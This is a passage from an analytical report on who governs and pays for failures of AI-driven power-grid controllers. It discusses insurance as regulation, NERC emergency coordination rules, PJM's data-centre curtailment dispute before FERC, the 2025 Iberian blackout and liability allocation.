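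$450,000 + $50,000 > 10,000 × d

or when d is below $50. But the limit reduces the total expected damage by $1.5 million a year. If the price difference reflects what the energy is worth to customers, the limit is worthwhile for everyone taken together whenever d is below $150.

| Price difference per MWh | Revenue lost | Does the utility accept the discount? | Is the limit worthwhile overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
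| $40 | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $100 | $1,000,000 | No | Yes |
| $200 | $2,000,000 | No | No |

In the middle row, the utility rejects a limit that would do more good than harm, because neither it nor the insurer would pay for most of the damage.

The insurer could instead make the limit a condition of cover. At a price difference of $100, complying would cost the utility $950,000 after its own expected savings, so it would pay a rival up to that much more for a policy without the limit. If there is no rival and the bank requires cover, the utility has to accept the limit or stop running the battery. A utility whose battery earns $15 million a year would accept the limit in all three cases, even the last, where the limit costs more than it saves. A veto can therefore make the insurer more effective but also give it too much power.

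The policy would also need an exception for emergencies, because the utility probably could not cite an insurance contract to refuse the reliability coordinator's order for 200 MW.

### Should insurers act as regulators?

The case for insurers is that they see claims from many clients and lose money if they misjudge them. The Cato Institute published a version of this argument in 2013, which said that courts see only the evidence that the parties bring them, and that government agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. Insurers can also move faster than legislatures. CSIS notes that Congress debated cybersecurity for decades while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. But CSIS also says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security.

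Insurers have very little data on losses from learned grid controllers. Trout argues that insurers can use engineering models where claims data is missing, as nuclear insurers do, and can require sensible precautions without knowing the exact risk. This works best for dangers that engineers already recognise, such as overheating cells. Insurers have a poor record with dangers they have not anticipated. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped well with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

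Many of an insurer's clients may also use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 20 utilities, each with a 1% chance of a $50 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, $100 million covers them in about 999 years out of 1,000. If all 20 claims depend on one flaw in a shared model, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but there is a 1% chance of owing $1 billion at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI companies insure one another through a mutual like NEIL and pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. This would help pay the claims but would not by itself make the flaw less likely. An insurer could reduce the damage by requiring utilities to install updates at different times, so that a bad version reached one site before the other 19.

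An insurer has little reason to prevent damage above the policy limit, because its losses stop there. Trout would require much higher limits and suggests at least $2 billion for the leading AI developers, but expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover well below that amount. A public regulator would still have to deal with damage that no policy covers, such as the uncompensated $190 million in the example.

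Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame instead of accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about clients' failures. The same incentive could discourage a utility from keeping the logs that engineers need to correct a grid controller. Trout's solution is strict liability, which makes the owner pay whether or not it was careless, so it has less to gain from hiding evidence. The Price-Anderson Act similarly requires reactor owners to waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat argue that insurers might deliberately preserve long-term risks because they depend on demand for cover, though Trout notes that other scholars dispute this.

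Researchers also disagree about whether competition leads insurers to reduce their clients' risks. Logue, in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, argues that it does, because insurers with safer clients can charge less and win more business. Trout points out that a rival can copy a safety code or poach the clients who have become safer, so the insurer that paid for the improvement may not profit from it. Mutuals and insurers without rivals have less of this problem, and most of the well-known successes involve mutuals. A mutual owned by utilities may therefore be the best candidate to supervise learned controllers. But its owners would be the companies it supervised, and if it were the only seller of compulsory cover, it would also have a veto over the controllers.

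## How are disagreements settled?

A power grid keeps running while the people in charge of it disagree, so methods of settling disputes differ mainly in how long they take.

| Way of settling a dispute | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of precedence | None, once agreed | Fixed logic blocks a command from the learned model |
| Assuming the worse case | Minutes | Neighbouring coordinators act as though an emergency exists |
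| Named final judge | Minutes to months | The reliability coordinator has the last word on a new remedial action scheme |
| Escalation to senior managers | Two weeks to a month or more | Officers of two grid operators try to reach a deal |
| Expert determination or arbitration | Usually months | An engineer decides whether a model was faulty |
| Regulator's ruling | Two months to several years | FERC accepts or rejects a change in market rules |

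An order of precedence settles disagreements quickly because the parties have decided in advance who prevails. If the learned model in the running example outputs a command for a voltage 6% above nominal, the fixed logic blocks it, even if there was a good reason for the command. A utility that thinks the reliability coordinator has misread the grid generally has to obey the coordinator's instruction first and dispute it afterwards. Precedence doesn't help when the two sides have equal rank, as neighbouring reliability coordinators do.

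### When coordinators disagree about an emergency

NERC's standard IRO-014-3, *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, covers this case. FERC approved it in November 2015. In December 2019 NERC moved the explanatory notes to a separate document without changing the requirements. The standard still appears to be in force.

Suppose coordinator A sees voltage falling near its border and fears that losing one more line would cause a collapse. Its neighbour B uses a different model of the same lines and sees nothing wrong.

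The two coordinators should already have written procedures for such events. The procedures must cover notifications, shortages of energy and capacity, voltage control, the exchange of information about outages, and regular communication. The coordinators must review the procedures every year, with no more than 15 months between reviews, and everyone who would have to act must agree in writing to each update. At this stage, B can therefore veto any task A wants to assign to it.

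Once A identifies an actual or expected emergency, B loses that veto, and the standard prescribes four steps:

1. A notifies the other affected coordinators.
2. If B disputes that there is an emergency, B must still operate as though there is one.
3. A writes an action plan.
4. B carries out the plan unless doing so would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement.

The grounds in the fourth step are almost the same as a utility's grounds for refusing an operating instruction, but they leave out physical impossibility. NERC included that ground in the standard's next requirement, which covers ordinary requests for help. An auditor would presumably not punish B for failing to do the impossible, but the wording doesn't explicitly protect B.

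B may still believe that A is wrong, but it may not act on that belief. If B ignores the alleged emergency or fails to carry out the plan without a valid reason, NERC's table classes the violation as "severe" and lists no milder grade. The same applies if A raises the alarm and then writes no plan. Coordinators are required to keep some of the voice recordings and operator logs for only 90 days, so evidence of whether the alarm was reasonable may be gone after that.

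The current version also applies more widely than the previous one. NERC replaced the old trigger, "Adverse Reliability Impact", with "Emergency", which its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard IRO-014-3* (2019) calls "a more inclusive term".

### Why it pays to assume the worse

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, L the loss if nobody responds, and c the cost of responding. If the response works, it is worthwhile when

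p × L > c

If a needless response costs $200,000 and a missed emergency costs $50 million, responding is worth the expense whenever the probability of an emergency is above 0.4%. If the response would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 0.8%.

A and B can therefore disagree about the facts and still have no reason to disagree about what to do. If A puts the probability of an emergency at 60% and B puts it at 2%, the expected loss on B's figure is still $1 million, five times the cost of responding. To justify doing nothing, B would have to be more than 99.6% sure there was no emergency, and A's warning is itself some evidence that something is wrong.

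Left to itself, B might still refuse, because it would pay for the response while most of the damage would occur in A's area. If B's area would suffer 5% of the loss, B's own interest favours acting only when

p > $200,000 / (0.05 × $50 million) = 8%

B's estimate of 2% is well below that. The standard solves this by giving the decision to A, which has the most to lose. Any European transmission system operator has a similar power to cut the trading capacity calculated for its region.

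### Where the rule breaks down

A has the opposite incentive, since it gains from B's response and may not have to pay for it. IRO-014-3 sets no penalty for a false alarm, no limit on the number of alarms and no compensation for B. A must use its own emergency procedures before it asks for ordinary help. The standard does not repeat that condition for disputed emergencies, so A could write a plan that makes B buy expensive power before A has done so itself.

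Even so, a long series of false alarms is a poor reason to ignore the next one. At the assumed costs, the rule breaks even if only one in 250 of A's alarms is real. By the formula used earlier for controller tests, B would need to see about 750 consecutive false alarms to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 250 are real. B does have good reason to ask for better alarm criteria at the next annual review.

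The rule is affordable because human operators rarely declare an emergency. A learned monitor that declared one every hour would cost its neighbours about $1.75 billion a year in needless responses. Before applying the rule to software, coordinators would need to cap the number of automatic declarations or have a person confirm each one.

The calculation also assumes that responding is safe. Suppose A's plan requires B to open a line, and that this has a probability q of causing damage D in B's own area. The plan is then worthwhile only when

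p × L > c + q × D

If q is 3% and D is $50 million, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. B's estimate of 2% is now below the threshold and A's estimate of 60% is still above it, so B would refuse and A would act. B can refuse if opening the line would push other equipment past a written limit, but a general belief that the plan is too risky is not a listed ground for refusal.

The rule does not resolve cases where two emergencies need opposite actions. Suppose coordinator A wants 300 MW more from coordinator B to support its voltage, while B believes a line between them is about to overload and wants to send 300 MW less. Each denies the other's emergency. Read literally, the standard requires each coordinator to carry out the other's plan, but the flow from B to A cannot increase and decrease at once. The standard names no higher body to choose between them.

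They may find an action that suits both. Disconnecting customers in A's area would support A's voltage and also relieve B's line, though the disruption would be serious. If no such action exists, they would have to compare expected losses. A 10% chance of a $50 million failure is an expected loss of $5 million, and a 2% chance of a $500 million failure is an expected loss of $10 million, so they should protect against the second. Nobody can produce reliable figures like these in a few minutes, so the joint procedures should set the order of priority in advance.

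### Escalation between grid operators

Grid operators also disagree about payments, data and the meaning of their agreements. These disputes can wait, and the operators' contracts usually send them to senior managers first.

The agreement between PJM and NYISO, New York's system operator, is an example. Under NYISO's *OATT Att CC Dispute Resolution Procedures*, in a version effective from January 2013, senior officers have 14 days to resolve a dispute once it reaches them, unless they agree in writing to take longer. They can also agree within that time to refer it to a person or organisation of their choice. If they do neither, the two operators must ask FERC's dispute resolution service to mediate. Either operator can decide at any point that the mediation has failed and start a formal proceeding at FERC.

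Neither side can therefore prevent a ruling by refusing to compromise. An operator that wanted one could take the dispute to FERC little more than two weeks after it reached the senior officers, although the agreement cannot require FERC to decide quickly.

Other procedures give a reluctant party more room to delay. A general dispute procedure in NYISO's tariff allows 30 days for informal talks. After that, the dispute goes to mediation or arbitration only if the parties agree in writing, so either party can refuse both.

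When escalation fails, a dispute can end up before a regulator, as happened with PJM and MISO. The two operators work under a *Joint Operating Agreement* dating from December 2003. By the start of 2011, MISO had two complaints against PJM before FERC, and PJM had one against MISO. They filed a joint settlement on January 4, 2011, and FERC approved it five months later. The settlement also committed them to review how they had been applying the agreement, and they jointly hired a consultant, Utilicast, for the review (MISO and PJM, 2026). They still carry out joint reviews every two years, which give them a chance to find differences in how they apply a rule before those differences lead to another complaint.

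### Arbitrators and experts

An arbitrator hears both sides and makes a decision that courts will normally enforce. In an expert determination, the parties instead ask a specialist a narrow technical question and agree by contract to accept the answer. The expert usually investigates directly, without a full hearing, so the process tends to be quicker than arbitration. The losing side has few grounds for challenging the answer, so the choice of expert is important.

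Grid organisations have long used arbitration. As of 2015, PJM's procedure gave senior representatives 30 days to settle a dispute before it could go to arbitration (PJM, 2015). The Midwestern body that enforces NERC's standards, MRO, provides for a meeting of senior representatives and then voluntary mediation, but any party can skip the mediation and go straight to arbitration.

Some disputes are unsuitable for arbitration. A draft from PJM (2016) let the parties agree to binding arbitration on many subjects, but sent disputes with PJM over questions of law and rate changes directly to FERC. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties to the case, while a new rate affects everyone who pays it.

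Whether an expert can help settle a dispute over a learned controller depends largely on how the question is worded. An engineer can answer "Did version 9 underestimate the temperature of the cells between 6 and 7 p.m.?" by running the recorded readings through that version again. "Was it reasonable to rely on version 9?" is better left to an arbitrator, because the answer depends on what the utility knew and what the contract required. Even the first question cannot be answered if the vendor has overwritten version 9, so the contract would have to require the vendor to keep every version that has run on the battery, along with the inputs.

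### The dispute over cutting off data centres

Only the body with the power to approve the rules can settle arguments about what they should be. Many people can take part in such an argument without being able to decide it, as happened with the PJM plan that FERC mostly rejected in October 2026.

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, but it has not been able to secure enough of them in its auctions. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6,623 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, and the next one fell 6,831 MW short. Both cleared at the maximum price. PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, 30,000 MW of it from data centres. In January 2026 its board decided to let large new customers connect before there was enough supply for them, on condition that they could be cut off first in a shortage.

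As early as March, PJM (2026) acknowledged in a planning document that it "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads to curtail demand". Utilities decide which of their customers to disconnect. By June 30, PJM's staff had replaced mandatory cuts with a register of large customers because several participants had questioned PJM's jurisdiction, according to a summary by PJM (2026).

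That same day, PJM's members, who include utilities, generators and large customers, took non-binding votes to advise the board. PJM (2026) told FERC that participants were considering proposals to secure enough supply for large new customers.

Six weeks later the board went back to mandatory cuts. On August 13, PJM (2026) filed a proposal for an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" that would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that opened after June 1, 2027, and to some expansions. A data centre could avoid the cuts by paying for enough new generating capacity to cover its demand. In a shortage, PJM would tell each local utility how many megawatts to shed, up to the amount used by new sites without their own supply. The utility would choose which customers to cut, following a state-approved plan. The American Public Power Association describes the aim as reducing the new sites' demand before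 cutting off traditional consumers such as households.

Expecting objections on two points, PJM argued that the plan respected the states because they would decide who lost power, and that new data centres deserved different treatment because their growth was causing the shortage. Both arguments have weaknesses. A state that did not want to put data centres first would still have had to respond to a federal scheme designed around them. The plan would also have exempted a 100 MW data centre that opened in May 2027 but covered an identical one that opened in July.

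Interested parties had until September 3 to comment on PJM's large load interconnection plan (Federal Register, 2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). FERC kept two small parts (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026) and left the question largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

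| Party | What it could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's board | File a proposal | Filed one that the members had not endorsed |
| PJM's members | Cast advisory votes and comment | Could not block the filing |
| Data centre companies | Comment, or bring their own supply | Avoided most of the plan |
| States | Comment, and regulate retail customers | Kept most of the decision |
| FERC | Accept or reject | Rejected most of the plan |

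In simple-game terms, the board and FERC together formed a sufficient coalition for this filing, and each had a veto. The process took almost nine months from the board's decision to FERC's ruling and didn't settle which customers would lose power first. PJM can still order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency, but it has no approved rule for cutting power to new data centres first. In November it filed different changes, under which it would study large new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

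### Why the right to file matters

PJM could put its plan to FERC because it has filing rights under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. A company with these rights can propose changes to its own rates and terms. It must show that the proposal is just and reasonable, but need not show that it is the best one available. The change generally takes effect after 60 days if FERC does nothing, but FERC rejected PJM's main proposals on day 57.

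FERC can accept or reject such a proposal, but it needs the company's consent to make substantial changes. PJM gave that consent in advance and told FERC that it could separate the parts of the plan, which may be why two parts survived.

Anyone without filing rights has to use section 206, which requires a complainant to prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable. Before PJM filed its own plan, its independent market monitor used this route to ask FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large customers it could not serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not met its burden of proof. FERC said the rejection was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues", as quoted by NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council. RTO Insider reported that FERC also said it expected PJM to file its own curtailment plan.

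The right to file can matter more than any number of advisory votes. Suppose the only question is how many hours a year a data centre may be cut off, and FERC would consider anything from 20 to 80 hours reasonable. PJM wants 80 and the states want 20. If PJM has the right to file, it proposes 80 and FERC accepts. If the states had the right, they would get 20. Once the limit is 80, the states cannot use section 206 to lower it, because 80 is still reasonable.

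FERC can start a section 206 case itself, as it did with its June order to the grid operators about large loads. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to respond, as FERC (2026) restated in August. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). But FERC must find that the existing terms are unlawful before it can replace them.

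PJM's members could only advise the board on curtailment, but they have a formal say over planning. They kept that say in June 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld FERC's rejection of a proposal by PJM's transmission owners that would have let PJM make planning decisions without the approval of its members' committee (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*).

The division of these rights is now in dispute. In July FERC's chairman warned that the commission would impose reforms if PJM did not change its governance by September. Howland (2026), in *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*, reported broad support for a more independent board, possibly with members' votes becoming advisory, and for giving states more influence. One proposal would have states share filing rights with PJM and the transmission owners. In *States cannot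 be granted filing rights under Section 205*, Kelliher (2026), a former FERC chairman, urged FERC to reject this proposal. The statute does refer to filings by public utilities, which states are not.

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, takes a broader view of FERC's authority. In *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* (2026), he argues that filing rights are central to governance and that FERC may reallocate them. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since FERC might be able to move rights between PJM and its transmission owners but not give any to the states. Under that reading, states would gain influence mainly through the choice of PJM's board, which would keep control of the proposals.

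The same rules would apply to learned controllers. If a grid operator filed special terms for batteries that run on learned models, a vendor or insurer could comment on them but could not submit a rival version for FERC to consider equally.

### One evening at the example battery

At 7 p.m. on a hot evening, the example battery is discharging 150 MW on the reliability coordinator's instruction. The vendor calls to warn that version 9 of its model gave wrong cell temperatures at another site, and asks the utility to switch the model off. The utility's engineers trust their own sensors and want to keep it running. The coordinator needs the 150 MW and has no view on the model.

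One workable arrangement, if the parties had put it in their contracts, would be as follows.

| Time | Question | Who decides | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Are the cells too hot? | Fixed protection, using the manufacturer's limit | Protection disconnects cells that reach the limit |
| Within an hour | Does the model keep running tonight? | The utility, which must stop it if the vendor reports a fault | The battery runs in its fallback state |
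| Within an hour | How much power does the grid need? | The reliability coordinator | The battery stays at 150 MW |
| About six weeks | Was version 9 faulty at this site? | An independent expert | The model stays off |
| Several months | Who owes what? | An arbitrator, if the contract's formula leaves any doubt | Each party bears its own costs |

During the first hour, everyone assumes the worst about both the model and the grid. The utility stops the model and an operator holds the battery at 150 MW by hand, which guards against both dangers at once. These precautions may conflict if the utility has never tested the fallback state at that output. In that case, the coordinator's instruction prevails unless the utility can cite a written equipment limit or another permitted ground.

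Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it. The vendor's warning alone is enough to stop it, but the utility may restart it only after the expert clears version 9 or the vendor supplies a corrected version that passes the agreed tests. The managers have 14 days to reach a deal, and the expert has another 31 days to replay the logs.

Suppose the expert finds nothing wrong. If the fallback earns $4,000 a day less than the model, 45 days without the model have cost $180,000. It may seem fair to charge the vendor, which raised the false alarm, but this could keep it silent next time. Say that the vendor had seen a 2% chance of a fault that would do $50 million of damage. The warning was worth $1 million to everyone together. But if the vendor's contract caps its liability at $5 million, the warning saved the vendor only

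0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

A vendor that expected to pay the full $180,000 for a false alarm would say nothing. If the utility, the insurer and the vendor each paid a third, the vendor would still have a reason to give warnings, and its $60,000 share would be large enough to discourage careless ones. The contract could make the vendor pay the full amount if it knew the warning was false.

If the expert confirms the fault, the vendor should pay the $180,000 and the cost of the repair, since its product caused the interruption. The coordinator's decision may also prove wrong, for instance if the grid never needed the 150 MW. NERC's standards do not set compensation for that, so the utility has to rely on the market's payment rules. To recover any of the loss from its customers, the utility has to ask the state commission, which may not rule until the next rate case.

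## What happens when responsibility is divided and the system fails?

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. Several companies helped control the voltage, and more than a year and a half later regulators and courts are still deciding which of them broke the rules and who must pay. Investigators have not named AI as a cause. The equipment involved followed fixed logic or needed a person to switch it.

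ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's TSOs, convened 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators to investigate. They presented their conclusions in March in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and stressed that they were not allocating liability.

### Ninety seconds

Voltage on a large grid depends on reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both:

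net reactive power produced = a × V² − b × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b depend on the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

Two slow oscillations of power crossed the grid in the half-hour before the collapse. In *Iberian blackout*, the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2026) traces the first to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a familiar swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators damped both by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded. They also switched off some equipment that had been holding the voltage down, and the voltage rose.

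Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's timeline for the 400,000-volt grid.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb from below 420,000 volts | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
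| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic schemes disconnect customers | Further trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens, and the grid collapses | All that remained |

Each trip made the next more likely because most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at 100 MW would absorb 10 at 50 MW and none after it tripped, so the voltage rose whenever output fell.

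The last line of defence, automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls, made this worse. Disconnecting customers normally helps, but here, as Bialek explains, it reduced the load on the lines again and raised the voltage further. The panel found that the schemes had worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage.

Before the blackout in Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation on that scale, according to the chapter reprinted by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*.

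### Who was meant to control the voltage

| Equipment | Who ran it | What it did as the voltage rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, nuclear and other conventional plants | Their owners | Responded automatically, but several absorbed too little |
| Large wind and solar plants | Their owners | Did not respond to voltage |
| Shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO | Waited for staff to connect them |
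| Transformer taps | Grid companies | Adjusted after a built-in delay |
| Rooftop solar panels | Households | Disconnected at a preset voltage |

Conventional plants had to meet a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how fast they had to respond, and they lost no money if they missed the target.

Wind and solar plants could have helped control voltage. EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had required them to be able to do so for many years but had not used the capability. Solar and renewables associations quoted by pv Europe argued that the law did not allow their members to take part. Both accounts can be true, since an owner may have to install equipment that the operating rules do not allow it to use.

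Red Eléctrica could schedule extra conventional plants the day before, reduce exports, switch lines and connect shunt reactors. At 12:32 it had about 58% of its reactor capacity connected. Staff had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and had no time to reconnect them. The operator could not change the protection settings inside private plants or control rooftop panels, and it could not see generators' reactive power shortfalls in real time, as pv magazine reports.

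The voltage limits left little room for error. Spain let its grid run at up to 435,000 volts but required generators to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected before the voltage reached their required limit.

### Three accounts of the same minute

Red Eléctrica (2026) responded to the panel's findings with a statement headlined, in Spanish, "Red Eléctrica did not fail." The company points to at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation while the transmission voltage was still within its limit, whereas grid operators plan for the loss of any one component. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the grid survived if conventional plants absorbed more reactive power, and notes that the panel did not list Red Eléctrica's scheduling among the causes.

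The generating companies blame how power plants were scheduled. A study commissioned by the utilities Endesa and Iberdrola, presented in Rouco's *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026), found too few conventional plants in the south and centre, where about a third of the 400,000-volt network was also out of use that morning. The head of the utilities' association, quoted in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), said the operator had failed to act on repeated warnings. A speaker at a parliamentary inquiry, recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados, also said that Iberdrola and others had reported abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning.

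In June 2025, Spain's government blamed the Iberian blackout on errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief's summary. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to regulate voltage, and the number connected on the day was the lowest that year, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

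The operator's and the generators' simulations are compatible. Rouco estimates that the grid could have lost 1,268 MW of renewable generation before the voltage collapsed at one southern substation. The three large trips in the panel's timeline total 2,010 MW, which exceeds that margin by 742 MW. With the five gas units that ran in Andalusia two days later, the margin rises to 2,758 MW. Reversing the operator's switching of lines and reactors raises it to 2,964 MW, though this leaves out what the oscillations might have done if nobody had damped them. Either change would have covered the shortfall. According to the operator's evidence, better performance by the conventional plants would also have covered it.

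Lawyers often ask whether the damage would have happened but for a party's conduct. If three parties each failed to do something that would have prevented a blackout, then under this test each of them caused the whole blackout, and the test gives no way to divide the cost among them.

None of the studies is neutral enough to settle the matter alone. Endesa and Iberdrola supplied the data for Rouco's study, and Red Eléctrica chose which of the panel's findings to emphasise. Grid operators from unaffected countries led the panel, but it had no members from generating companies. The panel's refusal to name a single cause fits the evidence best, because each side's simulations depend on the other side's equipment behaving as it did.

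### Which failures came from divided authority

Spain could still have had a blackout if a single company had owned every plant and wire. Faulty controls at a solar plant are an equipment failure. If scheduling ten conventional plants was too few, that was a planning failure by Red Eléctrica, which already had the power to schedule more. It could have automated its shunt reactors without taking authority from anyone, although it would have needed money and permission to recover the cost.

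Other failures arose between organisations.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Why nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants did not regulate voltage | Owners had the equipment, and regulators controlled the rules | The operating rules kept them at a fixed power factor |
| Conventional plants absorbed too little | Owners | Missing the target cost them nothing |
| Plants disconnected too early | Owners chose the settings, and the grid depended on them | Nobody checked enough of them after the first certification |
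| Plants shared a connection to the grid | Several producers | Their separate responsibilities were unclear |
| Rooftop panels tripped together | Manufacturers and rule-makers | Neither the operator nor the local networks could see them |

The failure in the third row was also partly one of equipment, because some settings broke the rules. But recommendations from Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC (2026), suggest a gap in supervision. In March, it called for periodic inspection of protection systems, checks on plants after certification, and a precise division of responsibility where producers share a connection. It also maintained that the system had the legal tools to guarantee supply on the day of the failure. The CNMC is now investigating the other parties, but it also approves the operating procedures, so a finding that the rules were inadequate would reflect badly on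 it.

### What changed afterwards

On June 12, 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, Spain revised its voltage procedure so that renewable plants could help control voltage. Putting the change into practice took months more. Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising individual plants, and Rouco shows that the minimum number of gas units running in Andalusia has changed markedly.

The panel recommended automatic reactors, voltage control by generators wherever possible, and the same 420,000-volt limit in Spain as elsewhere in Europe. Its recommendations are voluntary, but it wanted regulators to use incentives and penalties to make companies comply.

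Authority was also unclear during the recovery. In a report of September 30, 2026, the CNMC called the restoration swift and effective but found that some plants in the emergency plans were unavailable when the operator needed them. It told Red Eléctrica to monitor these plants more closely and keep their planned outages from coinciding (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). An operator that relies on other companies' plants to restart the grid therefore needs some say over when those plants close for repairs.

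### Who has paid for the blackout

Customers have already paid for part of the blackout. The CNMC set the cost of restoring the grid at €38.7 million and added it to electricity bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). When consumer groups objected, the CNMC replied that it had no power to charge the state budget instead.

The penalties will take longer. The CNMC opened its first cases in April 2026, one against Red Eléctrica and 19 concerning power plants (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026)), and by June there were more than 100. CNMC (2026) cautioned that opening a case against a company does not mean blaming it for the blackout, and some cases concern conduct on other days. On December 3, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)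 reported that the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor breaches. These cannot exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's case until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

Fines do not compensate the companies that suffered losses, so some have sued. The oil company Repsol is claiming €120 million from the three utilities that supplied its refineries and has named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*). Because Repsol had contracts with those utilities, it can sue them without first working out which distant plant tripped too early. Many insurers have also filed claims, some against Red Eléctrica.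 People in the industry expect the litigation to last more than two years.

### Who would pay for the example controller?

Suppose the example controller sets the voltage too high and destroys $20 million of machinery at a nearby factory. The vendor trained the model, the utility ran it and the reliability coordinator approved its limits. Khanna discusses a similar case in *Unified by Design* and finds it unclear whether the utility, the vendor or a public authority would be liable. No US statute specifically covers learned grid controllers, so a court would have to apply older rules to each party.

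The utility is the obvious defendant, but many utilities' tariffs, the approved terms on which they sell their service, limit their liability to gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Such a limit applied in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a case about New York City's 1977 blackout, but the state's highest court upheld a jury's finding that the utility had been grossly negligent. Four years later, in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, the same court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase during the blackout, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for that part of the building.

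The vendor's liability cap applies to claims by the utility, but not automatically to claims by the factory, which never signed the contract. The factory could sue for negligence or argue that the model was a defective product. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product in liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts it as one and makes manufacturers responsible for updates under their control. The directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, but covers only harm to individuals and excludes property used solely for work. The factory would therefore have to rely on other law, although a household could claim for a ruined refrigerator.

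The coordinator is harder to sue. FERC has let regional grid operators such as PJM limit their liability to gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The Texas Supreme Court went further in 2023 and ruled that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, shares the state's immunity from lawsuits. A federal agency that approves something is usually immune from lawsuits over its policy judgements, but not if it ignored a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine, alleging that the government had licensed it without the required test data. By that logic, an agency that skipped a compulsory check would be more exposed to a lawsuit than one that carried it out and judged badly.

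These limits can leave one party paying for another's mistake. Suppose a court finds the utility 50% at fault, the vendor 40% and the coordinator 10%, and local law lets the factory collect its full $20 million loss from any one of them. The utility pays it all. It should recover $8 million from the vendor, but their contract caps this at $5 million, and it recovers nothing from the coordinator. The utility therefore bears $15 million, or 75% of the loss, although it was only 50% at fault. If the law instead made each defendant owe only its own share, the factory would lose the coordinator's $2 million. And if the utility's tariff shields it completely, the factory may be able to pursue only the vendor.

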